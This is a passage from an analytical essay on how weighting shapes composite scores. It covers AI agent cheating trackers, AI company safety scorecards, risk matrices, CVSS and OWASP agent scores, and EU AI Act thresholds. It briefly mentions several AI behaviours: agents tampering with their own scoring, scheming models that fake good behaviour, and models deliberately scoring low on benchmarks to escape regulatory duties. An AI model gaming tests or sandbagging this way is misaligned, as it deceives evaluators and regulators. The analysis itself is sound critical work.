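Lower is better, so no positive weights on these three criteria could put Gemini 4 Neon ahead of the other two. A full total would be harder to calculate because the tracker has 16 results for GPT-6.2 Astra but only 8 for Gemini 4 Neon. Averaging the available results would compare the models on different tests.

The study by Li and colleagues has no AgentHarm result for Llama 4 Maverick. The model ranks last of twelve if we average its other three scores with equal weights, and tenth if we fill the gap with a perfect score. The effect is small here, but a developer whose model would fail a test badly still gains if the publisher skips missing results.

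Even a single column of the tracker is a composite. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), the cheating rate is the mean of 25 scenarios spread over 11 environments, so an environment with several scenarios counts for more than an environment with one. A model that always cheats in one scenario and never in the others gets 4 per cent, the same as a model that cheats in 4 per cent of runs in every scenario. A company deploying an agent would want to know which it was getting. The average also treats all cheating as equally serious, whether an agent tampers with its own scoring or, in Faisal's example, deletes a file that another team is still using.

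The tracker's front page has no overall score, but InternetUA and Faisal both put the cheating rates in their headlines, which in effect gives all the weight to one of the 17 benchmarks.

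## Scorecards for AI companies, 2023 to 2026

Scorecards grade AI companies on safety decisions that model tests don't measure, such as whether to let outsiders examine a model before release. The raters work mainly from documents the companies publish, and they have to decide how much weight to give a written promise, a research paper or a whistleblowing policy.

### How four scorecards set their weights

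The oldest of the four main scorecards, Stanford University's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), scored ten developers on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they disclose, such as the size of a model. Each question is worth one point, so a subject's weight is the number of questions about it. The third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), asked 20 questions about training data and 9 about computing power. It also split an earlier question about data sources into two, one on languages and one on subject areas, so the topic is now worth two points instead of one.

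Zach Stein-Perlman chose the weights for AI Lab Watch himself, according to how much each criterion matters for safety and how much it reveals. The site calls them "largely judgment calls". These are the figures from AI Lab Watch (2025) for three of its seven companies in July of that year, in per cent:

| Category | Weight | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 27 | 44 | 29 | 1 |
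| Preventing scheming | 21 | 3 | 8 | 2 |
| Boosting safety research | 14 | 68 | 56 | 28 |
| Preventing misuse | 12 | 12 | 4 | 0 |
| Preparing for extreme security | 12 | 3 | 5 | 0 |
| Sharing information on risks | 8 | 35 | 13 | 0 |
| Planning | 6 | 14 | 26 | 0 |
| **Weighted score** | | **27** | **21** | **5** |

Scheming means that a model fakes good behaviour and subverts safety measures to gain power. The category has 21 per cent of the weight, but all seven companies score between 2 and 8 on it, so it can add at most 1.3 points to the gap between any two companies' overall scores. Safety research has only 14 per cent of the weight, but its scores range from 0 to 68, so it can add up to 9.5 points.

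SaferAI, a risk-management non-profit, rates only safety frameworks, the documents in which companies set out how they will handle catastrophic risks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve of them on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted dimensions. Within each dimension, the raters weight the criteria by how important they judge them to be, and these weights vary widely. In a version that the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, used in one of its reports, good coverage of the known risks is worth 5 per cent of the total (25% × 40% × 50%), while the expertise of outsiders who look for unknown risks is worth about 0.5 per cent (25% × 20% × 30% × 33%).

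The fourth scorecard, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), was published in July and covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six domains. A panel of seven outside experts does most of the weighting. They read the evidence and give each company a letter grade in the domains they know, weighting the indicators as they see fit. The institute converts the letters to numbers (4.0 for an A, 0 for an F), averages the reviewers' scores within each domain, and then averages the six domain scores.

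Weighting the domains equally still gives indicators unequal weights, because one domain has ten indicators and three have four. If a reviewer weights the indicators within each domain equally, a company's strategy for existential safety counts for 4.2 per cent of the total, and whether it publishes its system prompts (the standing instructions to its models) counts for 1.7 per cent. Three of the four governance indicators concern whistleblowing, so whistleblowing would make up 12.5 per cent of the total.

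### The case for numbers

Stein-Perlman (2025) announced the new version of his site in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, writing that he didn't "feel great about the numbers" and mostly saw the scorecard as a collection of information. One reader asked why the site then had so many numbers. Another called it silly to score guesswork and asked what 37 per cent or 100 per cent would mean. Stein-Perlman replied that the numbers were much better than nothing and conveyed a lot of real information. One of the site's designers added that they help readers find the interesting parts of a very long text, usually where companies differ most.

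Stelling and colleagues give two further reasons for scoring companies. A score on a fixed scale lets outsiders see whether a company's commitments have weakened since last year. Scores also show what is feasible, since a company can hardly call a commitment impractical if a competitor has made it. They calculate that a framework combining the best passage from any company on each criterion would score 54 per cent, three times the median of 18 per cent. Wan and colleagues similarly argue that measurement gives companies a direction for improvement.

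These are good arguments for scoring each criterion, but weaker ones for adding up the scores. A reader can find the gaps between companies, or the best existing practice, in a table without totals. Totals can also mislead over time. The average on the transparency index rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 41 in 2025, but the 2025 edition had many new questions and several new companies, which may explain part of the fall. A clearer sign of decline is that AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025.

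### One point between first and second

These are SaferAI's scores for the five highest-ranked frameworks, in per cent:

| Company | Risk identification | Risk analysis and evaluation | Risk treatment | Risk governance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26 | 21 | 41 | 49 | **34** |
| OpenAI | 32 | 28 | 38 | 35 | **33** |
| G42 | 17 | 18 | 24 | 38 | 24 |
| Meta | 23 | 27 | 20 | 15 | 21 |
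| Google DeepMind | 22 | 21 | 27 | 12 | 20 |

Anthropic is ahead on treatment and governance, OpenAI on the other two. If we move a share $t$ of the total weight from governance to risk analysis, Anthropic's lead in percentage points becomes

$$\frac{-6-7+3+14}{4}-(14+7)\,t \;=\; 1-21t$$

The two companies tie when $t$ is 1/21, or 4.8 percentage points of weight. Moving six points puts OpenAI ahead by 32.8 to 32.6 and makes the weights 25, 31, 25 and 19 per cent. The extra weight on risk analysis would be easy to defend, since risk analysis includes stating how much risk the company will accept.

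The 4.8 is approximate because SaferAI rounds the scores in this table to whole numbers. Depending on the unrounded scores, a tie could require anywhere from about 1 to 9 points of weight. Readers can calculate the exact figure from the detailed scores and weights, which are public.

A single judgement could also reverse the order. SaferAI scores each criterion at 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100 per cent, and its researchers acknowledge that the line between "partially addressed" (25) and "moderately addressed" (50) is not always sharp. On a criterion with 5 per cent of the weight, that step changes the total by 1.25 points, more than Anthropic's lead.

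Anthropic dominates G42, and OpenAI dominates the other nine companies, so no weights on the four dimensions could put any of these ten first. The ranking ranges of Anthropic and OpenAI therefore both start at 1. The table is good evidence that their frameworks were the most complete of the twelve, but very little evidence about which of the two was better.

The one-point gap is also based on documents that have since changed. The researchers scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which the company replaced in February 2026. According to the Future of Life Institute, SaferAI last updated its ratings in July 2026, so the gap doesn't show the current ranking.

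The top place in the institute's own index is much harder to change by reweighting. Anthropic has 2.66 and OpenAI 2.28, and Anthropic leads in five of the six domains. OpenAI leads only in risk assessment, where both get a C+, so their scores differ by less than 0.4. If the other five domains shared the remaining weight equally, risk assessment would need at least 57 per cent of the total to put OpenAI first. A smaller share might be enough if nearly all the remaining weight went to existential safety, where both companies get a D+. In the previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), Anthropic had the best score in every domain, so no domain weights could have changed the winner.

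Anthropic also comes close to dominating OpenAI on the transparency index. It discloses more than OpenAI and omits only two things that OpenAI discloses: rewards for people who report flaws in the company's AI, and the policy on keeping and deleting data.

Letter grades need the same caution as rounded percentages. The institute's table gives OpenAI a C overall, but the accompanying text gives it a C+, because its score of 2.28 is just under the 2.3 boundary.

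### Meta and Google DeepMind change places

The scorecards disagree most visibly about Meta and Google DeepMind:

| Scorecard | Google DeepMind | Meta | Change of weights that would reverse the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| SaferAI | 20% | 21% | About six points, from risk analysis to risk treatment |
| AI Lab Watch, July 2025 | 21% | 5% | None |
| Future of Life Institute, July 2026 | 2.01 | 1.32 | None between domains |

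Google DeepMind is ahead of Meta in all seven categories of AI Lab Watch and all six domains of the institute's index, so changing the weights in those two scorecards can't explain their disagreement with SaferAI. As with ESG ratings, we have to look at what each rater counts and how.

Most of the difference comes from scope. Stelling and colleagues assessed only the safety frameworks, because they wanted to compare formal commitments without rewarding companies for publishing a lot. Meta's framework sets out concrete scenarios for how its models might contribute to a catastrophe, while Google DeepMind's relies more on phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". AI Lab Watch also counts testing and published research, where Google DeepMind has much more to show than Meta. A company with a careful framework and little research can therefore rank above one with the opposite record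 on the first scorecard and below it on the second, and both rankings can be right.

Differences in scope don't fully explain why the rankings differ. In its safety frameworks domain, the Future of Life Institute uses SaferAI's list of indicators but leaves the grading to its reviewers. They gave Google DeepMind a C and Meta a C−, whereas SaferAI ranked Meta higher. The reviewers may have judged the same kind of evidence differently. They also had newer evidence, since both companies had published new versions of their frameworks in April 2026.

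The scorecards are not fully independent either. Besides SaferAI's indicators, the institute uses AI Lab Watch's record of the companies' safety research, to which it adds later work. If an important paper is missing from the period that record covers, both scorecards could leave it out. Stein-Perlman stopped maintaining the site in September 2025, so the institute now has to collect all newer research itself.

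### Averaging seven reviewers

When $n$ reviewers grade a company and one of them lowers a grade by $d$, the average falls by $d/n$. Suppose all seven of the institute's reviewers had graded every domain. If one of them had marked OpenAI down by two full grades in each domain, for example from B to D, its total would have fallen by 2/7, or 0.29. OpenAI would have dropped from 2.28 to 1.99, just below Google DeepMind's 2.01.

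Not every reviewer graded every domain, so a reviewer can affect fewer domains but has a larger effect in each one. With four reviewers in a domain, the same false grade would lower the company's score there by 0.5.

There is no evidence that any reviewer did this. The institute chose reviewers for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest. It keeps their individual grades confidential, which may protect the reviewers from company pressure but prevents outsiders from checking for unusual grades.

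A median would resist this kind of interference better. Here are invented grades from seven reviewers for two companies in one domain:

| Company | Grades | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 2.7, 2.3, 2.3, 2.3, 2.3, 2.0, 2.0 | 2.27 | 2.3 |
| P, after one reviewer cuts 2.7 to 0.7 | 2.3, 2.3, 2.3, 2.3, 2.0, 2.0, 0.7 | 1.99 | 2.3 |
| Q | 2.3, 2.0, 2.0, 2.0, 2.0, 2.0, 1.7 | 2.00 | 2.0 |

The false grade puts P behind Q on the mean but doesn't change the median, which depends only on the middle grade. A reviewer who thinks a company deserves less than the median can't lower the median by exaggerating, because their grade is already below it. So if reviewers only want the result to be as close as possible to their honest grade, none can gain by lying. Gibbard's theorem doesn't rule this out, because it concerns procedures that must work whatever the participants want. A reviewer who wants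 P to finish below Q might still gain by lying.

The median also has a weakness when a panel is almost evenly split. If four reviewers give 2.7 and three give 2.0, the median is 2.7. If one of the four switches to 0.7, the median falls by 0.7 to 2.0, while the mean falls by only 0.29.

The median also ignores how strongly the minority disagrees. If four reviewers give a company a B and three give it an F, the median is a B, while the mean is 1.7, a C−. The three may be the specialists who noticed a serious problem. Because the experts on this panel come from different fields, losing that information could matter more than protecting against manipulation that nobody has observed. Medians would also produce many ties, because reviewers can give only letter grades.

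Even an honest reviewer can have more influence than the others when grades are averaged. A reviewer who uses the whole range from A to F separates the companies more than one who gives every company a C or a D, just as a criterion with widely spread scores has more influence than its weight suggests.

### What companies choose to disclose

Raters can grade companies only on the information available to them. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it often can't distinguish poor safety practice from poor transparency, and that it has to assume companies' official reports are true.

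Security is a good example, because companies have a legitimate reason to keep quiet about how they protect their models from theft. The institute leaves investment in such protection out of its index because companies rarely disclose it. Extreme security counts for 12 per cent of AI Lab Watch's overall score, and no company scores above 5 per cent in that category. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, by Wang, Huang and colleagues, separately assessed 16 companies and gave 11 of them zero for protecting their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A zero means the researchers did not find sufficient public evidence, so a company with excellent secret protection would get the same score as one with none.

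That assessment used only what companies had published themselves, not leaks or press reports. The researchers thought this fairer because companies then "control their scores". But a company can also raise its score just by publishing a statement. OpenAI scored highest, with 83.3 per cent, which is 25 of the 30 yes-or-no indicators. If each indicator counts equally, as that figure suggests, the promise to report publicly on models is worth seven points and the promise to reward outsiders who find flaws is worth two.

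Raters also disagree about how to interpret a lack of information. Some of the institute's reviewers found little to evaluate on whistleblowing at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others noted that nobody had reported any retaliation.

A company's score also depends on the effort it puts into the assessment. Wan and colleagues found that companies which prepared their own transparency reports and discussed them with the researchers scored considerably higher. In the institute's index, the five companies that answered its survey all rank above the four that didn't. Companies that care about safety may be more willing to answer, but answering also helps directly. Meta and Google DeepMind, for instance, used the survey to supply details of internal policies they had not published.

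The French company Mistral, which came last, objects that the index penalises open models. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reports that Mistral releases its models' weights, so its customers decide how to adapt a model and which safety controls to add. The objection has some merit, because one indicator measures whether a company stops users from removing safeguards by further training, which is very hard once anyone can download the model.

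But that indicator can't explain Mistral's result. If the nine indicators in that domain counted equally, full marks on this one would add about 0.07 to Mistral's 0.33, and the company would still be last. Mistral also has no published safety framework or whistleblowing policy, and a company can publish both without keeping its models closed. Alibaba, which also releases model weights, scored 0.87. In the 2025 transparency index, developers of open models scored above average as a group, though Mistral was among the bottom three.

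### Raters with a stake in the result

Two of the institute's ten indicators for information sharing concern its own activities. One is whether a company answered the institute's survey. The other is whether it endorsed the institute's statement of October 2025, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. If a reviewer weighted the ten indicators equally, each would be worth up to 0.07 on the overall score, which is too little to affect the top three. But Z.ai is ahead of Alibaba by only 0.88 to 0.87. Z.ai answered the survey and Alibaba did not, and Z.ai's chief executive also signed the statement.

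Counting the survey is reasonable, since answering questions about safety is arguably a form of transparency. Credit for the statement is harder to justify in an index of safety practices, because a company might take great care over safety and still oppose a ban.

Axios also points out that the institute has long campaigned for strong action on catastrophic risk and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. Their views affect the grades more than the ranking. Companies do worst on existential safety, where six of the nine get an F. Without that domain, Anthropic would still be first, but its overall score would rise from 2.66 to about 2.9, or from a C+ to a B−. The finding that no company did better than a C+ therefore depends on including existential safety.

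SaferAI had a more direct interest in one result. It helped to write the framework of G42, which then came third in its ranking, ahead of Meta, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. Stelling and colleagues disclose this in their notes. Even unbiased scoring could favour G42, because a framework written with the rater's advice is likely to contain what the rater looks for. G42's lead over Meta comes mostly from governance, where G42 scored 38 per cent and Meta 15. Moving about ten points of weight from governance to risk analysis would put Meta ahead. The World Bank had a similar problem when it advised governments on the regulations that it ranked. However, SaferAI publishes its reasons for every score, so readers can check G42's.

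Kevin Klyman, a lead researcher on Stanford's 2025 transparency index, took a job in October 2025 at Google, one of the companies the index rates. The team had already settled all the scores. Klyman had no further part in the project, and a colleague independently reviewed his contributions.

### Changes in practice and changes on paper

The best evidence that a scorecard changed what companies do comes from the transparency index. For the 2024 edition, Stanford invited developers to submit reports, and they disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 of the 100 questions. Every company that had taken part in 2023 published something new. These disclosures account for much of the rise in the average score from 37 to 58. Some companies also set up internal procedures for preparing the reports. The index measures disclosure, so publishing this information was a real improvement.

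Between 2024 and 2025, Meta's score fell by 29 points and Mistral's by 37, although the new questions may explain some of the decline. Wan and colleagues scored five members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, and all five ranked in the middle. The researchers suggest that large companies want to avoid an embarrassing rank but see little to gain from a high one.

The gap between what a document says and what a company does is wider for safety practices. SaferAI's criteria test whether a framework contains a commitment, and a company could meet them with a danger threshold set too high to be useful. The raters also publish specific advice on how each company could improve on every criterion, and a company can copy the wording of this advice without changing its practices. Elon Musk's xAI promised in its framework to share test results, then released Grok 4 without a model card,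 the document in which companies usually report them. A draft of the framework had included specific thresholds for dangerous capabilities. Grok 4 exceeded the ones for cyberattacks, and the final version, published a month after the model, left the thresholds out.

The web page for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) suggests how companies can raise their future scores "with relatively modest effort". Some suggestions involve publishing documents, such as a safety framework or a whistleblowing policy. Others, such as ending the power of OpenAI's leaders to override its safety advisers, would change how a company works. Reviewers found that the whistleblowing records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba did not match the companies' policies.

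Meta rose from sixth place to fourth in the July 2026 index after publishing a more detailed framework. The index may have encouraged this, but so may the law, since American and European rules on such documents were about to take effect and four other companies also published or updated their frameworks. The top four companies in the index all weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause if their models became too dangerous. Anthropic replaced its binding promise with recommendations for the whole industry, which reviewers sharply criticised. It still got a B− for its framework and came first overall, because averaging let its strengths elsewhere make up for the broken promise.

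Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Axios that the survey is "already having an impact in internal discussions" at the companies. He may be right, but he gave no example of a decision that changed. He also thought the rising number of answers showed that the companies care. This is weak evidence, since answering earns credit in the index. xAI, which had responded to earlier surveys, also did not answer this one.

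## Risk scores and legal thresholds, 2008 to 2026

Some scores determine what people have to do. A security team may fix only the flaws that score above a certain number, and European law puts extra duties on providers of AI models that cross a threshold. The people who supply the inputs to such scores therefore often want the result to be low.

### Risk matrices

Many organisations rank dangers with a risk matrix, a grid with likelihood bands along one side, severity bands along the other, and a priority in each cell. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, Cox (2008) showed that such a grid can rank a smaller risk above a larger one.

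Suppose a firm counts a chance of 50 per cent or more as high, and a loss of £500,000 or more as high. A hazard that is high on both gets high priority, one that is high on only one gets medium, and the rest get low.

| Hazard | Chance | Loss | Expected loss | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | £150,000 | £90,000 | Medium |
| B | 40% | £350,000 | £140,000 | Low |
| C | 30% | £450,000 | £135,000 | Low |
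| D | 10% | £650,000 | £65,000 | Medium |

Both medium-priority hazards have a smaller expected loss than both low-priority ones, so a manager who can address only two of the four would do better to pick at random than to follow the matrix. The ranking fails because the likelier hazards here cause smaller losses. Cox called matrices "worse than useless" for such cases, which are common because frequent accidents tend to be minor. A cautious manager might still put D first because one large loss could ruin the firm, but the same caution would move A further down.

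Cox also showed that if every top-priority risk is to be larger than every bottom-priority one, a top-priority cell must never share an edge with a bottom-priority cell (Eight to Late, *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management*, 2009). Risk grows along a shared edge, so a hazard just inside the top-priority cell at the low-risk end would be smaller than one just inside the bottom-priority cell at the high-risk end. The firm's grid passes this test but still gets medium and low the wrong way round.

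Julian Talbot (2018) defends risk matrices as a way to start a discussion and keep a workshop on track, but warns that people with an agenda can produce misleading ratings. In one example, someone who wants hazard A to get less attention only has to estimate its probability at 49 per cent.

### Multiplying ratings

Engineers use a related method, failure mode and effects analysis, to decide which possible faults in a product to fix first. They rate each fault from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and how hard it is to detect, then multiply the three ratings.

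The ratings are ordinal, so they give the order of the steps but not their size. A fault rated 4 for frequency does not necessarily occur twice as often as one rated 2. Suppose fault P has ratings of 9, 2 and 4, and fault Q has three 4s. Multiplying the ratings puts P first by 72 to 64. If the engineers keep the same judgements but number the ten steps from 0 to 9 instead of 1 to 10, Q comes first by 27 to 24.

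A cut-off makes the product of the three ratings easier to game. If a firm requires action only on scores above 100, a fault with three 5s needs action because it scores 125, but lowering any one rating to 4 brings the score down to 100 and removes the requirement. A fault with the maximum severity of 10 and 3 on the other two ratings scores 90, so it needs no action either. In 2019 a joint handbook of the American and German car industries replaced the product with a table that gives priority to severity.

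### From categories to a vulnerability score

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) gives flaws in software a score from 0 to 10. An assessor picks a category for each of several questions, such as whether an attacker needs an account. In version 3.1, each category stands for a number. For a flaw that affects only one system, the two parts of the score are

$$\text{impact}=6.42\,[1-(1-C)(1-I)(1-A)]$$

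$$\text{exploitability}=8.22\times V\times K\times R\times U$$

$C$, $I$ and $A$ are the harm to the system's confidentiality, integrity and availability, each worth 0, 0.22 or 0.56. The other four letters stand for the attacker's route, the complexity of the attack, the privileges it needs and whether a user has to act for it to succeed. The score is the sum of the two parts, capped at 10 and rounded up to one decimal place. A flaw rated worst on all seven scores 9.8, which is "critical". If the same flaw requires the attacker to have an ordinary account, $R$ falls from 0.85 to 0.62 and the score falls to 8.8, which is "high".

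Critics objected that the specification did not justify these constants. The American standards agency NIST (2022) therefore compared the version 3 formula with the opinions of the experts who maintain it. The scores differed by 0.13 points on average and by 0.40 at most. This is good evidence that the formula reproduces the experts' judgement, but not that their judgement predicts real damage. Version 4.0 replaced the formula with a lookup table. It sorts the possible answers into 270 groups, which experts helped to rank.

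### Half a point on one AI factor

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, has built a scoring system for AI agents on top of CVSS 4.0, reasoning that the same flaw does more harm in an agent that can act on it. For example, a flaw that exposes a database is worse if the agent can also email the contents to a competitor.

The assessor gives the agent 0, 0.5 or 1 on each of ten factors, such as autonomy, access to tools and memory. If $B$ is the CVSS score and $F$ the sum of the factors, then

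$$\text{score}=\left[B+(10-B)\times\frac{F}{10}\times T\right]\times M$$

$T$ is 1 if attackers already use the flaw, 0.97 if someone has demonstrated an attack and 0.5 if neither is true. $M$ is 1 if the safeguards are weak or absent, 0.83 if they are partial and 0.67 if they are strong. Scores of at least 7.0 but below 9.0 are high, and scores of 9.0 or more are critical.

In one of OWASP's ten worked examples, an attacker gradually changes the goal of an online assistant, which then gives inaccurate answers. The CVSS score is 2.1, but the factors add up to 6.5 and raise the total to 7.1. The assistant gets a full point for one factor, self-modification, because it "updates its own goal state". OWASP's rubric reserves the full point for agents that can change their tools or control flow, or write and run code. It gives half a point to agents that can change only their own prompts or settings,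 which seems closer to this case.

| Self-modification | Sum of factors | Score | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.5 | 7.1 | High |
| 0.5 | 6.0 | 6.7 | Medium |
| 0 | 5.5 | 6.3 | Medium |

OWASP tells users to ignore score differences within a severity band but to act on those that cross into another band, so this half point matters. All ten factors count equally, even though OWASP lists four that most affect this kind of attack and self-modification is not one of them.

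The safeguards rating leaves much more room for gaming. Strong safeguards reduce $M$ to 0.67, which limits any flaw's score to 6.7, so a single judgement can lower OWASP's most severe example from 10.0 to medium. OWASP asks for proof that safeguards work before an assessor lowers $M$, and describes the 0.67 value as provisional.

OWASP also warns users not to average scores from different flaws, because averages of ordinal values have "no meaningful interpretation". But $F/10$ is itself an average of ten ordinal ratings. The system separates flaws less well than CVSS does. It rates seven of the ten examples critical and the other three high, whereas their CVSS scores range from low to critical.

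The system does give useful advice on what to repair. When most of a score comes from the factors, OWASP recommends restricting the agent instead of patching the flaw. Its examples also give a reason for each factor's rating, so anyone can dispute the ratings, as above. There is no evidence that anyone has manipulated a factor to get an agent approved. But developers have an incentive to do so, because they supply much of the information and OWASP suggests using the scores to decide how much review an agent needs before release.

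### The European Union's compute threshold

Under the EU's AI Act, providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" have extra duties, such as testing for dangers and reporting serious incidents. A model is in this class if it has "high impact capabilities", meaning it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. The law presumes a model has these capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The European Commission can also designate a model below that threshold.

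A common estimate of training compute, in operations, is six times the number of parameters (adjustable numbers in the model) times the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens needs about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, which is just below the threshold, and training it on two trillion more tokens would take it over.

A rule with a single criterion has no weights to dispute, and developers can calculate in advance whether a model will cross the threshold. They have two weeks to notify the Commission and may argue that the model exceptionally poses no systemic risk, according to Pinsent Masons, a law firm. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), from Technology's Legal Edge, reports that the Commission's guidelines allow developers to base this argument on the model's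 capabilities.

Critics object that compute is a poor measure of danger. CERRE (2025), a think tank, criticises the reliance on one-dimensional thresholds. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (2025) points to more efficient training and to distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's answers, both of which can produce a capable model with less compute. A developer could also stop training just below the threshold. A cluster of models slightly below 10²⁵ would suggest that developers were doing this, but there is no published evidence of one. The Commission can designate models below the threshold, which makes stopping short less attractive.

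So far, the visible dispute has been over where to set the threshold. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted to raise it to spare local firms. This is open lobbying rather than gaming, and there is also a technical case for changing the threshold, which dates from 2023. In April 2026, Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that he expected tens of models to exceed the threshold within months, and that the Commission had not committed to updating it. The European Commission's *Article 51* page, which includes the July 2026 amendments, still lists the threshold as 10²⁵.

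### Seven criteria without weights

When the Commission considers designating a model itself, it must take into account the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. There are seven:

- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- the training compute
- the kinds of input and output
- results on benchmarks and other tests of capability
- the model's reach among businesses in the EU
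- the number of registered end users

The annex gives no weights and doesn't say how many criteria a model must meet. The European Commission's *Recital 111* page calls for an "overall assessment". Here are two imaginary models, both below the compute threshold:

| Model | Training compute | Test results | Business users in the EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 4 × 10²⁴ | Average | 40,000 |
| Q | 9 × 10²⁴ | Among the best | 300 |

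The Commission could designate P for its reach, Q for its capabilities, both or neither. To designate either, it must show that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models, and the developer can ask for a reassessment or challenge the decision in court. In practice, the Commission could also hardly justify designating a model while leaving out one that dominates it, meaning one that exceeds it on every criterion.

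The Commission has almost all the discretion. A scientific panel can alert it to a model but can't designate one. The Commission can also amend the list of criteria (myctrl.tools, *Article 52.4*).

An unweighted list can cover dangers that nobody foresaw, and it gives developers no score to keep just below a threshold. However, the Commission can decide on a result first and then emphasise the criteria that support it. In *Regulating Uncertainty*, Carey (2025) argues that the Act turns systemic risk into a flexible but uncertain legal category. There is no evidence that the Commission has used this freedom to favour or punish a company.

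### A proposed formula

In October 2025 the Commission's Joint Research Centre published six studies by outside experts on how to apply these rules. They treat compute, capabilities and reach in separate reports, and they do not represent the Commission's position. Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025), in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, come closest to a formula, though only for capabilities. They took the results of more than 30 models on four benchmarks and calculated weights from the main direction in which the results vary together:

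$$2.60\,\text{MMLU-Pro}+3.27\,\text{GPQA}+2.30\,\text{MATH}+1.98\,\text{HumanEval}-5.25$$

GPQA and MATH here refer to the hardest sets of questions in those tests, and HumanEval tests programming. The paper sets the threshold at 0.99, the score of OpenAI's GPT-4o, as an illustration. The regulator would choose the actual reference model and, in a simpler version, could also choose the weights.

Developers who want to avoid the extra duties would have a reason to make their models do badly on these tests. For example, a model that gets 75, 50, 55 and 90 per cent, in the order of the formula, has a score of 1.38. Its score would fall below the threshold if it lost 12 percentage points on GPQA, the benchmark with the largest weight, or 20 on HumanEval.

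To save money, Hobbhahn and colleagues also suggest exempting any model that gets less than 65 per cent on MMLU-Pro, without running the other tests. The same model could then escape by losing just over 10 points on MMLU-Pro, instead of the 15 required by the formula alone. A model with 64 per cent on MMLU-Pro and 90, 95 and 95 per cent on the other tests would also escape, although its score under the formula would be 3.42. Such uneven results are unlikely because the four tend to rise together. The percentages are only illustrative.

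Hobbhahn and colleagues expect a poor result to hurt a developer's reputation, and would let the regulator's own measurement override the developer's. That override depends on the regulator's capacity to run tests. The EU's evaluation unit had 36 staff when the Commission gained its enforcement powers in August 2026, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

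A companion study, *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation* (Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025), covers how to decide whether a model counts as general-purpose. It measures four kinds of ability and compares several ways of averaging them. A model with levels of 4, 4, 4 and 1 scores 3.25 with the ordinary average, 2.83 with the geometric and 2.29 with the harmonic. If the threshold were 3, the model would count as general-purpose only under the ordinary average. The study does not prescribe an average or a threshold.

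### One threshold for each danger

AI companies' safety frameworks usually avoid adding up risks. They set a separate threshold for each dangerous capability, and crossing any one of them is supposed to trigger safeguards. OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, set a model's overall risk at its highest rating in any category. Here is how that design compares with an equally weighted average, using made-up scores from 0 to 100:

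| Model | Biological weapons | Cyberattacks | Autonomy | Average | Act if the average reaches 50 | Act if any score reaches 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V | 85 | 20 | 15 | 40 | No | **Yes** |
| W | 75 | 75 | 75 | 75 | **Yes** | No |

The main argument for separate thresholds is that they don't let V's weakness at cyberattacks offset its knowledge of biological weapons, because being bad at hacking doesn't make a model less able to help start an epidemic. The argument for a combined score is that one capability can make another more dangerous. Model W scores 75 for both cyberattacks and autonomy, so it might carry out cyberattacks on its own, but it reaches none of the separate thresholds.

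Each design also has a different weak point. Under the average, V escapes action only if biological weapons have less than about 48 per cent of the weight, with the rest split equally between the other two. Under separate thresholds, there are no weights, but V escapes if the company raises the biological threshold from 80 to 90.

The outcome also depends on who runs the test and which result counts. Suppose a model's true risk score is 82, the threshold is 80 and each test has a standard error of 5 points. A single test will miss the danger 34 per cent of the time. If a company runs three independent tests and reports only the lowest score, it will miss the danger 72 per cent of the time. If one score above the threshold is enough to classify the model as dangerous, three tests will miss the danger only 4 per cent of the time, but they will also produce more false alarms.

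Most AI companies set the threshold, run the tests and sell the model themselves. The EU's code of practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act, asks companies to divide responsibility for risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) describes four roles: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. Dividing the roles can separate the people who check a result from those who want to release the model, but the code still lets companies decide how much risk they will accept.

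There is no public proof that a company has picked a convenient test result to stay below a threshold. Outsiders rarely see discarded test runs, so they could seldom detect this. In the closest documented case, xAI removed the draft thresholds that Grok 4 had exceeded, but its reason is not public.

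## Defences, and what each costs

A publisher accused of choosing its weights to favour someone can show the scores other weights would have produced. This defence is easy to adopt because it needs no new data and doesn't change the published score.

### Reporting how much the weights matter

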